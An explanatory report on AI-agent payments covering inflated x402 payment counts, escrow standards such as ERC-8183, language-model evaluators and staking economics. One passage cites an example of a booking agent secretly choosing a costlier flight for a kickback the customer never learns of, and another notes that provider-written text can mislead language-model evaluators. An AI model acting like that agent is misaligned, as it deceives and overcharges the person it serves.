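An operator can pay itself through x402 almost for free, because facilitators cover the network fee. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 136.7 million payments on Base came to about 356,000 dollars, or a quarter of a cent each. Operators also have a reason to pay themselves, since public rankings such as x402scan order services by number of payments, and some projects promote their tokens with such figures.

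Ling and colleagues classified payments by tracing where the paying wallets got their money and where the recipients sent it. They call a payment fictitious if a wallet pays itself, or if the payment is within a group of wallets whose money never leaves the group. They call a payment internal if both wallets belong to one group, usually because the same account funded them, but some of the group's money leaves. They call all other payments unattributed.

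| Type of payment on Base | Share of payments | Share of value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21.2% | 54.1% | 82 cents |
| Internal | 63.8% | 16.8% | 9 cents |
| Unattributed | 15.0% | 29.1% | 63 cents |

Most of the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025. All three stopped within two seconds of one another.

The largest internal group belongs to a payment service called lnpay. One account funded 337 wallets with $40 or $50 each, and these wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay. The service received roughly $416,000, 98% of which went back to the funding account. The operator may have been inflating its figures or recording real customers' purchases through wallets it manages for them, and Ling and colleagues do not claim to know which. In either case, the 31.6 million payments should not be counted as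 purchases by independent buyers.

Grouping the wallets by operator also shows how few parties are involved. The busiest 112 wallets made more than half of all payments on Base, but Ling and colleagues found that just three operators accounted for more than half. On the receiving side, three accounts received more than half of the payments on Base, and one account received 65% of those on Solana.

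Ling and colleagues conclude that at most $20.3 million of the $44.1 million on Base could reflect genuine demand. They could trace only $187,861 from apparently unconnected buyers to services in Coinbase's directory. Genuine demand could be lower than that, because the researchers may have missed links between buyers and sellers, or much higher, because some genuine services never joined the directory.

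### Tokens and fees

Token speculation also inflated the early counts, though in this case the buyers did pay someone else. In October 2025, a project called PING let people create units of its memecoin, a token with no purpose beyond speculation, by making x402 payments. Ling and colleagues found a jump of about 1.5 million payments a day around its launch, and Chainalysis attributed a large portion of x402's early activity to it. These findings do not give PING's share of all payments, and they cannot show how many people had an AI agent buy the token.

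After PING, the number of payments rose while the number of payers fell. About 175,000 wallets made an average of 23 payments each in October, compared with about 47,000 wallets making an average of 920 each in December. A growing market would normally attract more buyers, so this pattern fits a few operators running large numbers of automatic payments.

On 1 January 2026, Coinbase started charging a fee for each payment it settled, and the daily number of payments began its largest sustained fall. This is consistent with many payments being worth making only when they were free. The evidence is not conclusive, because some of the large groups of wallets shut down in the same month, and Ling and colleagues could not separate the effects of the two.

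### Telling an agent from a script

TRM's analysis also examines which of the remaining payments came from agents. Hodge first removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. This left $25.62 million, or 49% of the total. These filters could still let through a group like lnpay's, whose 337 wallets look like 337 buyers.

Hodge then used two tests to identify agents. A payer passed the permissive test if a facilitator had submitted its payments, the average payment was below 1 dollar and the amounts varied. The strict test also required activity over several months, and either payments to more than one seller or an entry in an ERC-8004 registry of agents. Payers that passed the strict test accounted for 0.6% of the 25.62 million dollars (about 154,000 dollars), and those that passed the permissive test accounted for 7.5% (about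 1.9 million dollars).

The true figure could lie outside this range. The data-cleaning agent in the example, which buys address lookups from a single service at one cent each, would fail both tests because it always pays the same price. An agent that rents computing time for several dollars an hour would also fail. A simple script that buys services at different prices could pass the permissive test. Hodge chose the price rule assuming that an agent tries out different services, and acknowledges that the rule may miss single-purpose agents.

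Chainalysis reports signs of more regular use. According to Grigera Naón, the median wallet in late 2025 waited 73 days after its first deposit before it paid for anything. By the third quarter of 2026, the median wait was only 18 minutes. About 90% of the active wallets Chainalysis examined received another deposit within 30 days, up from 71% a year earlier. Developers may now rely on agents for everyday work, but an operator that funds its own wallets automatically would produce the same pattern. In the data from Ling and colleagues, the wallets behind fictitious payments stayed active for a median of 220 days, compared with 16 days for customers of advertised services.

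### What buyers pay for

According to FintecDaily's account of the Chainalysis report, the largest category of purchases was answers from AI models, followed by data and search. Other purchases included financial information and checks on smart-contract code. Wallets that Chainalysis placed in the United States made 88.1% of the payments for model answers, while Chinese wallets made 0.1%. Chainalysis attributes the low Chinese share to the free models available in China. Chinese wallets made about 90% of the payments for code checks, mostly to one service, AgentLISA.

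TRM's monthly breakdown of the sellers it could identify shows large shifts in spending. In late 2025, much of the money went into creating memecoins, and one AI analysis service had a burst of sales. One payment contract then dominated the first half of 2026. Spending on AI services recovered in mid-2026, mainly through one intermediary that routes agents' payments. A category's share can therefore depend on one or two businesses.

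Most sellers earn almost nothing. In June 2026, Coinbase's directory contained 25,163 offers on Base, but they shared only 811 receiving accounts. Of these accounts, 624 had received at least one payment, and their median income since opening was $3.96. When Ling and colleagues contacted the 910 web hosts behind the offers, only 474 replied with a request for payment.

### Purchases by card

Card payments leave no public record, so only the card networks, banks and companies involved can count the ones agents make. Visa's report distinguishes small payments between programs from consumer-sized purchases, which it describes as well suited to cards. It puts payments through the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) at only about 25,000 dollars by April 2026, but that figure does not measure card use. Public data on MPP can miss card payments altogether, as in Dune's *Agentic payments* dataset, which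 includes MPP payments only if they settle on the Tempo blockchain.

Nobody can calculate x402's share of agents' spending without card totals. One agent booking a flight by card could spend more than thousands of agents buying one-cent lookups, so small x402 totals do not show that agents spend little overall.

### Who decided to pay

Suppose the ledger shows a one-cent payment from the data-cleaning firm's wallet to the address-checking service. The agent may have doubted an address and bought a lookup, the firm's owner may have approved the purchase, or a script may run the same lookup every night. All three would leave the same entry, because the wallet's signature proves only that someone or something had access to the key.

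The time of day when a wallet is active is only weak evidence of whether a person or an agent chooses its purchases. Ling and colleagues measured how much each wallet's activity varied over 24 hours, where 0 means constant activity. The median was 0.79 for customers of advertised services and 0.08 for the wallets behind fictitious payments. The customers' daily rhythm suggests that people start much of the work, but an agent that a person starts in the morning may still choose every purchase itself.

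Ling and colleagues found 491,587 paying wallets on Base, but the number of agents could be higher or lower, because one company can run many wallets and several agents can share one. Hodge notes that most participants do not use the registries where people can declare that they own an agent, and that nobody verifies the declarations. To find out who decided on a payment, an investigator would need the company or its wallet provider to hand over the agent's logs and the wallet's spending rules.

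## Escrow and the judging of work

*SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) calls the gap between paying for work and getting it done "payment-service decoupling". Escrow narrows this gap by holding the fee until someone has judged the work, so how well it works depends largely on who judges and how.

### The data-cleaning job under ERC-8183

ERC-8183, the draft escrow standard for Ethereum, would take the job through these steps:

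1. The shop's agent creates the job. It describes the work, sets an expiry time and names the evaluator. It can name the firm as provider now or later.
2. The firm proposes a price of 10 dollars.
3. The shop's agent funds the job, and the contract takes 10 USDC from its account.
4. The firm cleans the list and submits a reference to it, 32 bytes long. The reference can be a hash of the file.
5. The evaluator approves the work, and the contract pays the firm, minus any fees. If the evaluator rejects the work, the contract returns the money to the shop.
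6. If the evaluator does neither before the job expires, anyone can tell the contract to refund the shop.

The evaluator can be a third party, the shop itself or another smart contract that runs a test. Crapis and colleagues provide no way to appeal a rejection or an expiry, whoever the evaluator is.

Once the shop has funded the job, it cannot take the money back by itself. This protects the firm while it works, unless the shop is also the evaluator. An evaluator can reject a job before the firm submits anything, so a shop in that role can cancel the job after the firm has started.

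The contract also holds only the money. The firm delivers the list outside the blockchain, so the shop may have a usable copy before any verdict. A dishonest shop acting as its own evaluator could keep the list and recover its 10 dollars, either by rejecting the work or by letting the job expire.

An outside evaluator doesn't gain from a refund, but its fee can bias it toward approval. The standard's reference code pays an evaluator only when it approves the work. With a fee of 5%, the evaluator would earn 50 cents for approving the list and nothing for rejecting it. A flat fee for either verdict would remove this bias.

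*SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce*, by Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), lists worse possibilities, including bribery and a provider that secretly controls its own evaluator. In the public discussion of ERC-8183, one contributor proposed assigning evaluators pseudo-randomly so that requesters cannot choose their own.

### What else the parties have to trust

Xu argues that escrow of this kind requires trust "only" in the contract's code and the blockchain, but the reference code for ERC-8183 also requires trust in an administrator, who can replace the contract's code and set the fees. The contract looks up the fees when the evaluator approves the work, not when the shop funds the job, so the administrator could raise them to as much as 100% of the price while the firm is working.

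The code also omits a check required by the standard's text, which says funding should fail if the price differs from the one the requester expects. Without that check, the firm could raise the price just before the shop's payment goes through, and the contract would lock up the higher amount if the shop had authorised it to take that much. Companies that deploy their own version can fix both problems, but a firm or shop would have to read the deployed code to know whether they had.

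Requesters can attach a further contract, called a hook, that runs before and after most steps. A hook might, for example, refuse providers with poor reputations. A faulty or malicious hook can also block the evaluator's approval until the job expires. Hooks cannot stop refunds, so the requester would then get its money back and the provider would lose its fee. Crapis and colleagues warn requesters to check their hooks, but the provider should also inspect the hook before starting work.

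### The Agent Commerce Protocol

ERC-8183 formalises a pattern already in use at Virtuals Protocol, a blockchain platform for AI agents. Virtuals calls its version the Agent Commerce Protocol (ACP). Forkast's *The Machine as Buyer* distinguishes it from OpenAI and Stripe's protocol with the same initials, which was for purchases inside ChatGPT.

A job in Virtuals' ACP has four phases: request, negotiation, transaction and evaluation. During negotiation, the parties agree on the price, the timetable and the criteria for success, and store a "Proof of Agreement" on the blockchain, according to Delphi Digital's *Virtuals Agent Commerce Protocol (ACP)*. ERC-8183 requires only a description of the job. Written criteria give the evaluator a definite standard and make it easier to check later whether a verdict was reasonable.

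The seller determines how definite the criteria are. According to the documentation for *acp-cli*, a tool that lets agents use the protocol, a seller can describe its deliverable in free text or in a JSON schema, a machine-readable description of a data format. For example, a schema could require every customer record to have a name and a postcode. A program could then find records without postcodes, but a record with the wrong postcode would still fit the schema.

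Delphi Digital describes the evaluators as independent, and Google Cloud's *Virtuals Protocol* calls evaluation the "final trust checkpoint" of a transaction, but the software makes independent evaluation optional. The examples for *acp node*, an earlier toolkit, include a complete job with no evaluator. In the sample code for Virtuals Protocol's *acp-node-v2*, the buyer names itself as evaluator and approves whatever it receives, adding the comment "Looks good". Developers may well replace that line, but an agent that ran it unchanged would pay for any work delivered, regardless of quality.

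Virtuals also has an agent that tests other agents before they "graduate" on the platform. It checks whether a new agent follows the steps of a job, uses the right format and gives consistent results. Its entry in a registry run by QuickNode lists a price of 0.01 and a service time of 180 minutes. This screening can keep out agents that don't work at all, but the shop can't use it to tell whether the firm cleaned this particular list. An operator could also change its agent after the test.

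### Four alternatives to an evaluator's opinion

A program can test some conditions directly, without anyone's opinion. This is reliable as long as the test covers everything the buyer wants. If the contract pays for any customer list without exact duplicates, an empty list would pass, so the test must also require that every distinct customer in the original file is still there. Sun and colleagues use a similar example, in which a program sorts a list of numbers. The output has to be in order and contain exactly the numbers in the input, each as many times as it appears there.

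A contract that runs the test on a blockchain needs the data to be on the blockchain too. Sun and colleagues tested contracts that recomputed the hashes of documents of about 6 to 42 kilobytes. Each check used 3 to 21 times as much computation as an ordinary approval. For a customer list, privacy would be a bigger problem than the extra computation, because the shop would publish its customers' names and addresses on a public ledger.

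A zero-knowledge proof can avoid this. The firm and the shop first publish hashes of the original and the cleaned list. The firm then computes a proof that the two lists satisfy the agreed test, and the contract checks the proof without access to either list. The proof is convincing if the proof system is sound and the hashes belong to the right files. Producing it may take too long or cost too much for a 10-dollar job. The proof also shows only that the lists satisfy the agreed test, so it won't reveal misspelt addresses if the test doesn't check for them.

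A402 relies on trusted hardware, which proves only which program produced the output, so that program has to include the acceptance test. The shop also has to trust the manufacturer, and trust that the hardware's signing keys are secret and that the measurement correctly identifies the program. An honest firm may have to wait for its fee while the manufacturer repairs a security flaw, if the hardware cannot issue valid proofs in the meantime.

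With acceptance unless challenged, often called optimistic verification, the firm claims that its work meets the agreement, and the contract pays after a fixed period unless someone successfully objects. This costs little when disputes are rare, but a lack of objections is evidence of good work only if an honest challenger was watching, could detect any fault and had the money to object. For a private customer list, the shop is probably the only possible challenger, and inspecting the list may cost it more than the 10 dollars at stake.

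These methods can handle similar names in the customer list only if the parties agree on a rule in advance, such as merging records that share a telephone number. Otherwise, an evaluator still has to decide.

### Guarantee closure

A sound test is of little use if the escrow doesn't use its result. Sun and colleagues developed a criterion called guarantee closure to find such failures. They first list the guarantees a task needs, such as payment only for work that meets the agreement. A workflow has closure if some step establishes each guarantee, under stated assumptions, and every later decision that depends on the guarantee uses it.

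They call a missing guarantee a hole. The data-cleaning job has a hole if nobody checks the list. A break occurs when one step establishes a guarantee and a later step discards it. For example, a program might find 40 duplicates in the returned list, but the escrow pays anyway because it checks only for the evaluator's approval.

Two of the guarantees concern acceptance. Soundness means that bad work does not pass, within a stated margin of error or unless an attacker spends a stated amount. A system could be sound by rejecting everything, which would make it useless to the firm, so it also needs completeness. This means that an honest provider with good work has some way to get it accepted in time and at a cost that is reasonable for the job.

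Sun and colleagues assessed 12 systems and standards and found that none fully guaranteed soundness or completeness. Seven supported soundness under extra assumptions. The other five included x402 and the Machine Payments Protocol, which authorise payments but do not judge work. ERC-8183 and Virtuals' ACP failed on completeness because their evaluators can refuse to answer and the provider has no other way to get paid.

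The researchers then simulated eight workflows, which differed in whether a program could check the work, whether payment happened on the same blockchain and whether the workflow checked a verdict before paying. They assessed 68 individual guarantees. In the original workflows, 9 held from start to finish. With every proposed repair in place, 16 held, 12 demonstrably failed and 40 were undecided because the researchers had neither proved them nor shown that they failed.

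One repair let the provider start an objective check itself if the evaluator was silent or wrongly rejected the work. It raised the number of good submissions with a usable acceptance from 4 to 6 out of 11. The other five had defective approvals, for example because they referred to a different task, and the rule allowed a new check only after silence or a rejection. Closure makes this kind of failure visible, since the approval and the fallback each worked as designed.

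The criterion depends on the list of requirements the analyst draws up. A hole or an undecided guarantee does not mean that anyone has lost money. A workflow can also have closure for sorting numbers without being suitable for anything else. The criterion seems most useful for finding where to make a repair.

### Letting the provider start the check

Sun and colleagues also ran the unchanged ERC-8183 escrow on a local blockchain. The provider's job was to compute a document's hash, which has only one correct value. They used four documents and compared three ways of deciding on payment.

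| Who decides | Bad work paid for | Good work paid for | Late cases paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator alone | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 12 |
| A program that only the evaluator's operator can start | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 | 0 of 12 |
| A program that the provider can also start | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 | 0 of 12 |

The researchers constructed these cases, so the figures do not measure error rates in actual use. The evaluator paid for all 12 bad submissions because the test had it approve them. Of the 16 good submissions, it rejected 4 and ignored 4. The result shows that the escrow does not protect against such an evaluator.

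Replacing the evaluator's opinion with a program stopped the bad payments. It did not help the eight providers whose good work had gone unpaid, because the operator could still decline to run the program. They were paid only when they could start the program themselves.

ERC-8183 lets an evaluator approve work after the expiry time as long as nobody has claimed the refund. A late approval therefore pays the provider only if it reaches the blockchain before the refund, which returns the money to the requester. Neither version of the program paid after expiry, so a provider that can start the check still has to do so in time.

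In a further test, eight language models each did eight hashing tasks themselves. All 64 attempts obtained the right hash from the tools, but only 55 final answers followed the required format. One small model, Qwen3.5 4B, misformatted all eight of its answers. A more tolerant reading rule, which extracted the hash without changing it, recovered all nine misformatted answers. Without that rule, a provider could do the job correctly and go unpaid because of a formatting error.

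The researchers then tampered with the 64 recovered submissions. When only the evaluator had to approve, the escrow paid for all 64 with swapped evidence about the input and all 64 with a replaced hash. The program that the provider could start rejected every altered submission, and it paid for all 64 correct ones when the evaluator's operator stayed silent.

### Language models as evaluators

Hashing is unusually easy to check. For work that calls for judgement, the evaluator in an agent market is likely to be a language model. Sun and colleagues gave 14 models the same 120 answers to users' requests from HelpSteer2, a public dataset. People had already scored each answer for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and the sample contained 24 answers at each score. The researchers counted scores of 3 and 4 as good enough to pay for, which made 48 good answers and 72 weak ones. The models saw the scoring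 instructions but not the human scores.

| Evaluator | Weak answers approved (of 72) | Good answers not approved (of 48) | Share of approved answers that were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57 | 4 | 44% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 28 | 17 | 53% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19 | 19 | 60% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 16 | 25 | 59% |

The last column follows from the other two. For example, the smallest model approved 44 good answers and 57 weak ones. Since 40% of the sample was good, paying for everything would have worked almost as well as using this model. The larger models approved fewer weak answers but withheld payment for more of the good ones. Moving from the 9B model to Qwen3.6 Plus would spare the requester 3 payments for weak work, but 6 more providers would lose their fee for good work.

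Which evaluator is better depends on the cost of each mistake. If accepting a bad list costs the shop 10 dollars and an unfair rejection costs the firm 10 dollars' worth of work, the 9B model is slightly better, because it makes 38 such mistakes on the 120 answers and Qwen3.6 Plus makes 41. If bad work did ten times as much harm, the stricter model would be better. The requester and the provider will rarely agree on how much each mistake matters, which is a reason to choose the evaluator before the job starts.

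The sample has more weak answers than many markets would, and a different mix would change the last column. People also disagree about helpfulness, especially when choosing between scores of 2 and 3, so some of the models' apparent errors may be reasonable judgements. A contract with specific criteria might produce better verdicts than a general question about helpfulness.

Some models sometimes gave no usable verdict. GLM-5.3 gave none for 39 of the 120 answers, in 38 cases because it reached its output limit before giving a score. Under ERC-8183, a missing verdict leads to a refund, so the provider goes unpaid because the evaluator failed.

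Sun and colleagues passed all the verdicts through the escrow. When they accepted only verdicts in the exact format, 232 of 1,920 jobs expired without a decision. When they read the verdicts more tolerantly, only 141 expired and the escrow made 67 more payments, 27 for good answers and 40 for weak ones. It carried out every verdict correctly in both versions.

### Why adding evaluators may not help

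One remedy is to ask several evaluators and follow the majority, which works well when they make different mistakes. If each of seven evaluators is independently wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 3.3% of the time.

Evaluators that use the same model, instructions or sources tend to make the same mistakes. To see how much this matters, let each of n evaluators be wrong with probability e, and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two. Any two evaluators' errors are independent when r is 0, and the evaluators are always right or wrong together when r is 1.

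Write 1 for an error and 0 for a correct verdict. Each verdict then has variance e(1 − e), and each pair has covariance r × e(1 − e). There are n verdicts and n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance of the share of wrong verdicts is

[n × e(1 − e) + n(n − 1) × r × e(1 − e)] / n² = e(1 − e) × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

With independent evaluators, r is 0 and the variance is e(1 − e)/n. The correlated group therefore has the same variance as a smaller, independent group of size

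effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

For seven evaluators with a correlation of 0.5, this gives 7 / (1 + 6 × 0.5) = 1.75, so the shop would pay for seven opinions and get the equivalent of fewer than two independent ones. Adding more evaluators barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here.

The effective number measures how much the share of errors varies, but the chance of a wrong majority also depends on how the errors come to be correlated. In a simple case constructed by Sun and colleagues, all the evaluators copy a single verdict with probability r and otherwise judge independently. If each evaluator has error rate e, they are all wrong together with probability at least r × e, however many there are. With e at 20% and r at 0.5, that probability is at least 10%. Seven such evaluators reach a wrong majority about 11.7% of the time, compared with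 20% for one evaluator and 3.3% for seven independent ones.

Other committees with the same correlation could do better than 10%, but a buyer who knows only the number of evaluators, their error rate and their correlation cannot rule out that figure. Wrongful payments depend on the error rate and correlation for bad work, which may be higher than the averages across all jobs. A provider also writes the material that the evaluators read, and a passage that misleads one copy of a model will probably mislead the others.

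In the test on 120 answers, Sun and colleagues formed every possible committee of one, three, five and seven members from eight small models. The typical committee approved 44 or 45 of the 72 weak answers, whatever its size. Results varied less among larger committees. Single models approved between 19 and 67 weak answers, and committees of seven approved between 42 and 50.

Correlation may not be the main cause here. Five of the eight models approved more than half of the weak answers on their own, and majority voting among such evaluators raises the error rate even when they are independent. If each of seven independent evaluators is wrong 60% of the time, their majority is wrong 71% of the time. The researchers did not separate the two effects, so we cannot work out the value of r for real evaluators from their figures.

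Requiring every evaluator to agree is stricter, but it can leave more good answers unpaid. Qwen3.5 9B approved 19 weak answers alone and 17 when a second model, Gemma 4 E4B, also had to approve. Gemma rejected none of the 19, and the two that dropped out did so only because it gave no usable vote on them. Adding a third model, Ministral 3 3B, and requiring all three to agree cut the number to 13, but more good answers went unpaid. When two votes out of three were enough, 34 weak answers were approved, so a good single evaluator can be safer than a majority that includes poor ones.

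Choosing evaluators that rely on different models and evidence should lower r, though a buyer would need to measure their errors on known examples to be sure. For the customer list, a program that counts duplicates and a person who checks 20 addresses would probably share fewer errors than seven language models reading the same file.

### What a record of approval can show

After the job, the blockchain holds the firm's reference to the list, the evaluator's approval and perhaps a code for the reasons behind it. This record can be exactly the same whether the firm returned a clean list or returned rubbish that a careless evaluator approved. Sun and colleagues prove more generally that if a permitted record is compatible with both good and bad work, nobody can tell from the record alone whether the approval was wrong.

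A hash of the list helps, because anyone who has the file can later confirm that it is the one the firm submitted. But ERC-8183 also permits other kinds of reference, some of which don't tie the record to specific content. Even with a hash, an investigator would need the file itself and the agreed criteria to judge the work. The record can show on its own that the submitted file passes a stated test only if it includes a proof of this.

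Existing public records fall well short of this. Among the first 10,000 agents registered under ERC-8004 on Ethereum, Sun and colleagues found 980 feedback records and could read the supporting documents for 219. None of the 219 named a task in any of the places the researchers searched. Two referred to real payments, but neither identified the work being paid for. As of May 2026, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found no working copy of ERC-8004's registry for independent checks on any of the three main blockchains it studied.

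A more useful record would link the task, the submitted file, the method of checking, the evidence and the verdict. IETF's *VCAP* (2026), a draft proposal, would tie evidence of delivery to the transaction the buyer authorised and leave the escrow to an outside payment service. The evidence would still come from someone's check. The record could show who approved the list and on what grounds, but it would not correct a careless check.

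Even a careful check covers only what the firm sends back, so it would not reveal a stolen copy of the customer list.

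## Stakes, slashing and staking pools

Escrow puts only the 10-dollar fee at risk, while the data-cleaning firm can make 200 dollars by selling a copy of the customer list. A stake is meant to make that sale unprofitable by making the firm forfeit a larger sum if someone shows that it sold a copy.

### From deposit to forfeiture

Suppose the firm locks 800 USDC in a smart contract before it receives the file. The terms must specify in advance what counts as misconduct, who rules on it and who receives the forfeited money. They must also prevent the firm from withdrawing the stake as soon as the job ends, because a stolen list may take weeks to surface. EigenLayer is a system on Ethereum in which people's deposits guarantee the work of outside services. Depositors must wait 14 days to withdraw, according to Blockdaemon, a company that runs software for such services.

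EigenLayer lets each service decide how accusations, evidence and rulings work. The conditions for slashing are optional and "sit outside of the EigenLayer protocol", according to *Intro to Slashing on EigenLayer* from EigenCloud, the platform that EigenLayer now belongs to. LayerZero, which carries messages between blockchains, has a slashing contract that the security company Zellic has reviewed. Each request to slash is backed by a bond and goes into a queue. Only the contract's owner can carry out the request, and only before it expires. If the owner does so, whoever posted the bond gets it back.

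Gitcoin's *Staking/Slashing* (2026) lists enforcement "without human judgment" among the advantages of slashing. That description fits Ethereum, which slashes a validator, one of the computers that confirm transactions, only for breaking a few very specific rules, such as signing two conflicting blocks. The two signatures prove the offence, and eth2book's *Part 2* notes that validators earn a reward for reporting such evidence. A stolen customer list leaves no comparable proof on the ledger, so a person or a committee has to weigh the available evidence.

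After a ruling against the firm, the contract can burn (destroy) the staked tokens or pay them to someone. Burning punishes the firm but doesn't compensate the shop. Services on EigenLayer can instead choose redistribution, which sends the tokens to an account they name when they set up the guarantee and cannot change later. EigenCloud's *Redistribution* lists compensating harmed parties as one use. But the service controls that account, so the shop gets its money only if the service passes it on.

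### How large the stake has to be

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a rational offender weighs the gain from a crime against the punishment multiplied by the chance of suffering it. The same reasoning gives the minimum stake. Let g be the gain from cheating, S the stake, and q the probability that the firm loses the stake after cheating. The firm keeps g and its fee in either case, so cheating changes its expected profit by

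g − q × S.

Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

S > g/q.

With a gain of 200 dollars and a q of 0.25, the stake must exceed 800 dollars, which is 80 times the fee. If the ruling also recovered the 200 dollars, a stake above 600 dollars would be enough, but a smart contract cannot recover money that a thief paid elsewhere.

The formula assumes that the firm's owner cares only about the average outcome. An owner who dreads losing 800 dollars may need less deterrence, and one who is about to close the business may need more. The formula also depends on the thief's gain, not the shop's loss. If a leaked list costs the shop 5,000 dollars, a stake of just over 800 may prevent the leak but would cover less than a fifth of the loss if the leak happened anyway.

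Gitcoin equates the cost of attacking a network with the capital at risk. That holds only if an attacker is certain to lose the capital. If the probability of losing it, q, is 0.25, an 800-dollar stake imposes an expected cost of 200 dollars. Even 0.25 may be too high for stolen data. It would mean, for example, that half of all stolen lists surface and that investigators trace half of those to the right firm while the stake is still there.

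| Chance of losing the stake after cheating | Stake must exceed | Yearly cost of locking it, at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 dollars | 10 dollars |
| 25% | 800 dollars | 40 dollars |
| 5% | 4,000 dollars | 200 dollars |
| 1% | 20,000 dollars | 1,000 dollars |

The last column assumes that the firm could otherwise earn 5% a year on its money. Forty dollars a year is bearable if the firm does 100 such jobs one after another, since each then costs it 40 cents. But a stake that the firm can withdraw or reuse after three days gives little protection against a list that surfaces after two months. If each job ties up its own 800 dollars for 90 days, the cost per job is

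800 × 0.05 × 90/365 ≈ 9.86 dollars,

or nearly the whole fee. A shorter period costs less but lowers q, and a lower q calls for a larger stake.

### Twenty jobs on one stake

The firm can save money by letting several customers rely on the same deposit. If 20 shops do so, the firm can sell all 20 lists for a total of 4,000 dollars and lose at most 800, so it gains 3,200 dollars even if every shop catches it.

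The size of the shared stake needed depends on how the thefts come to light. If the firm sells the lists as one batch, the thefts are exposed together or not at all, so q is still 0.25 and the stake has to exceed 16,000 dollars, which is no cheaper than 20 separate stakes. If each theft has an independent 25% chance of exposure, and one exposure costs the whole stake, the chance of escaping altogether is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. A shared stake of about 4,013 dollars would then be enough. A thief can choose how to sell, so the shops should probably plan for the larger figure.

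EigenLayer had a version of this problem in its first design, where any service could slash everything people had deposited with an operator, the company that runs the services' software. According to CoinLab's *Restaking and slashing risks explained* (2026), operators now earmark a share of their deposits for each group of duties. Only the service that created the group can slash that share, and the shares cannot add up to more than 100%. Two services can no longer rely on the same money, but one service can still accept any number of jobs against its share.

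### The price of a bribed evaluator

Evaluators can also cheat. An evaluator without a bond risks only its future earnings, which Sun and colleagues point out may be close to nothing for a new account. A small bribe would then be enough to corrupt it, however much the escrow holds.

They calculate how large a bond would prevent this. A random draw picks a committee whose members have each posted a bond b for the job, and the escrow pays after t approvals. Anyone who approves bad work loses the bond with a probability of at least q. A bribed member therefore wants at least q × b in compensation, and the attacker needs t such members, so a successful attack costs at least t × q × b on average. It doesn't pay if

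b > g/(tq).

The firm could gain at most the 10-dollar fee by getting bad work approved. If a committee of seven needs four approvals and q is again 0.25, each bond has to exceed 10/(4 × 0.25) = 10 dollars, which seems affordable.

The figure changes if the same committee also decides whether the firm sold the customer list. If four votes are enough to clear the firm, a guilty firm would pay up to 800 dollars to save its stake, so each evaluator's bond has to exceed that amount. Together with the firm's own stake, the deposits behind a 10-dollar job would total more than 6,400 dollars.

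The bound covers attackers who own some of the evaluators' accounts, if they had to fund each bond before the draw. It also assumes that honest evaluators reject bad work and that forfeited bonds go to someone other than the attackers. The second assumption fails if the attackers secretly control the account that receives the bonds. Sun and colleagues add that penalizing only wrongful approval may push evaluators to reject anything doubtful, and an honest provider would then lose its fee.

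### Misconduct that nobody can prove

As q approaches zero, the required stake grows without limit. A larger stake doesn't produce evidence about q, and Sun and colleagues warn that for work that calls for judgement, there may be no evidence for any positive value of q, because the record of an approval can look the same for good and bad work.

Better detection can reduce the stake a firm needs. The shop could add a few different invented customers to each copy of its list, so that it could trace a leak to the firm that received that copy. Raising the chance of detection, q, from 0.25 to 0.5 would cut the minimum stake from 800 to 400 dollars. But the shop also has that copy and could leak it to frame the firm.

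EigenCloud, which sells guarantees of this kind, argues in *The Missing Layer in Agentic Payments* that Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Coinbase can identify agents or record what they did but cannot make anyone pay for a bad outcome. It presents its own approach as the only one that combines neutral records, proof of what ran and capital at risk. Its main example is an agent that is supposed to book the cheapest flight. The agent picks a slightly more expensive one because the airline pays a kickback to a company that routes the request, and the customer never finds out.

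If the customer never finds out, q is zero and no stake would deter the kickback. Someone would first have to show that a cheaper flight was available at that moment. The same article marks EigenVerify, EigenCloud's service for settling such disputes, as "proposed". It also promises a system with no human in the loop, but EigenCloud's own documentation advises services to add governance, delays and veto periods to their slashing rules.

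### Honest mistakes and manipulation

A bond also has no effect on an evaluator that sincerely believes a bad list is good. A provider who can mislead the committee doesn't need to bribe it. Sun and colleagues show that an attack then costs no more than the cheaper of the two methods. If writing a submission that fools the evaluators costs 50 dollars on average, raising their bonds from 10 to 1,000 dollars makes bribery expensive, but the provider can still attack for an average of 50 dollars by misleading them.

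Large penalties also fall on evaluators who make honest mistakes. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TRUST*, propose a system in which people, programs and language models check pieces of a model's reasoning, and they work through the payoffs of a human auditor who is wrong 30% of the time. The auditor earns 6 units for a correct vote and loses 8 if slashed, which happens after at most half of its wrong votes. (Auditors with poor records face the higher rates.) In the worst case, an honest auditor expects

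0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 3 units per vote.

An auditor who always votes wrongly and is slashed half the time expects to lose 4. A bribe would have to make up the difference of 7.

A larger penalty raises the price of a bribe but reduces the honest auditor's expected income. With a penalty of 28 units, the honest auditor expects 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 28 = 0 and has no financial reason to take part. The smallest bribe that would work at that penalty is 14 units. A higher penalty would make honest auditors lose money on average, so the system would have to pay them more to protect against larger bribes. This example is a calculation, not a trial with real stakes, and it assumes that the system can tell a correct vote from a wrong one.

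### Letting outsiders post the stake

A small firm may not have 800 dollars to lock up. A staking pool collects the money from outside depositors, who earn a return and lose part of their deposit if the firm misbehaves. The largest pools rely on restaking, in which people who have already deposited ether to help secure Ethereum let the same deposit guarantee other services. On EigenLayer, they delegate their deposits to an operator and run no software themselves, but a slash against the operator reduces what they can withdraw.

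Depositors need a return that covers the use of their money and the risk of losing it. If they could earn 5% elsewhere and expect a 2% chance each year of losing everything, a stake of 800 dollars should cost the firm at least

800 × (0.05 + 0.02) = 56 dollars a year.

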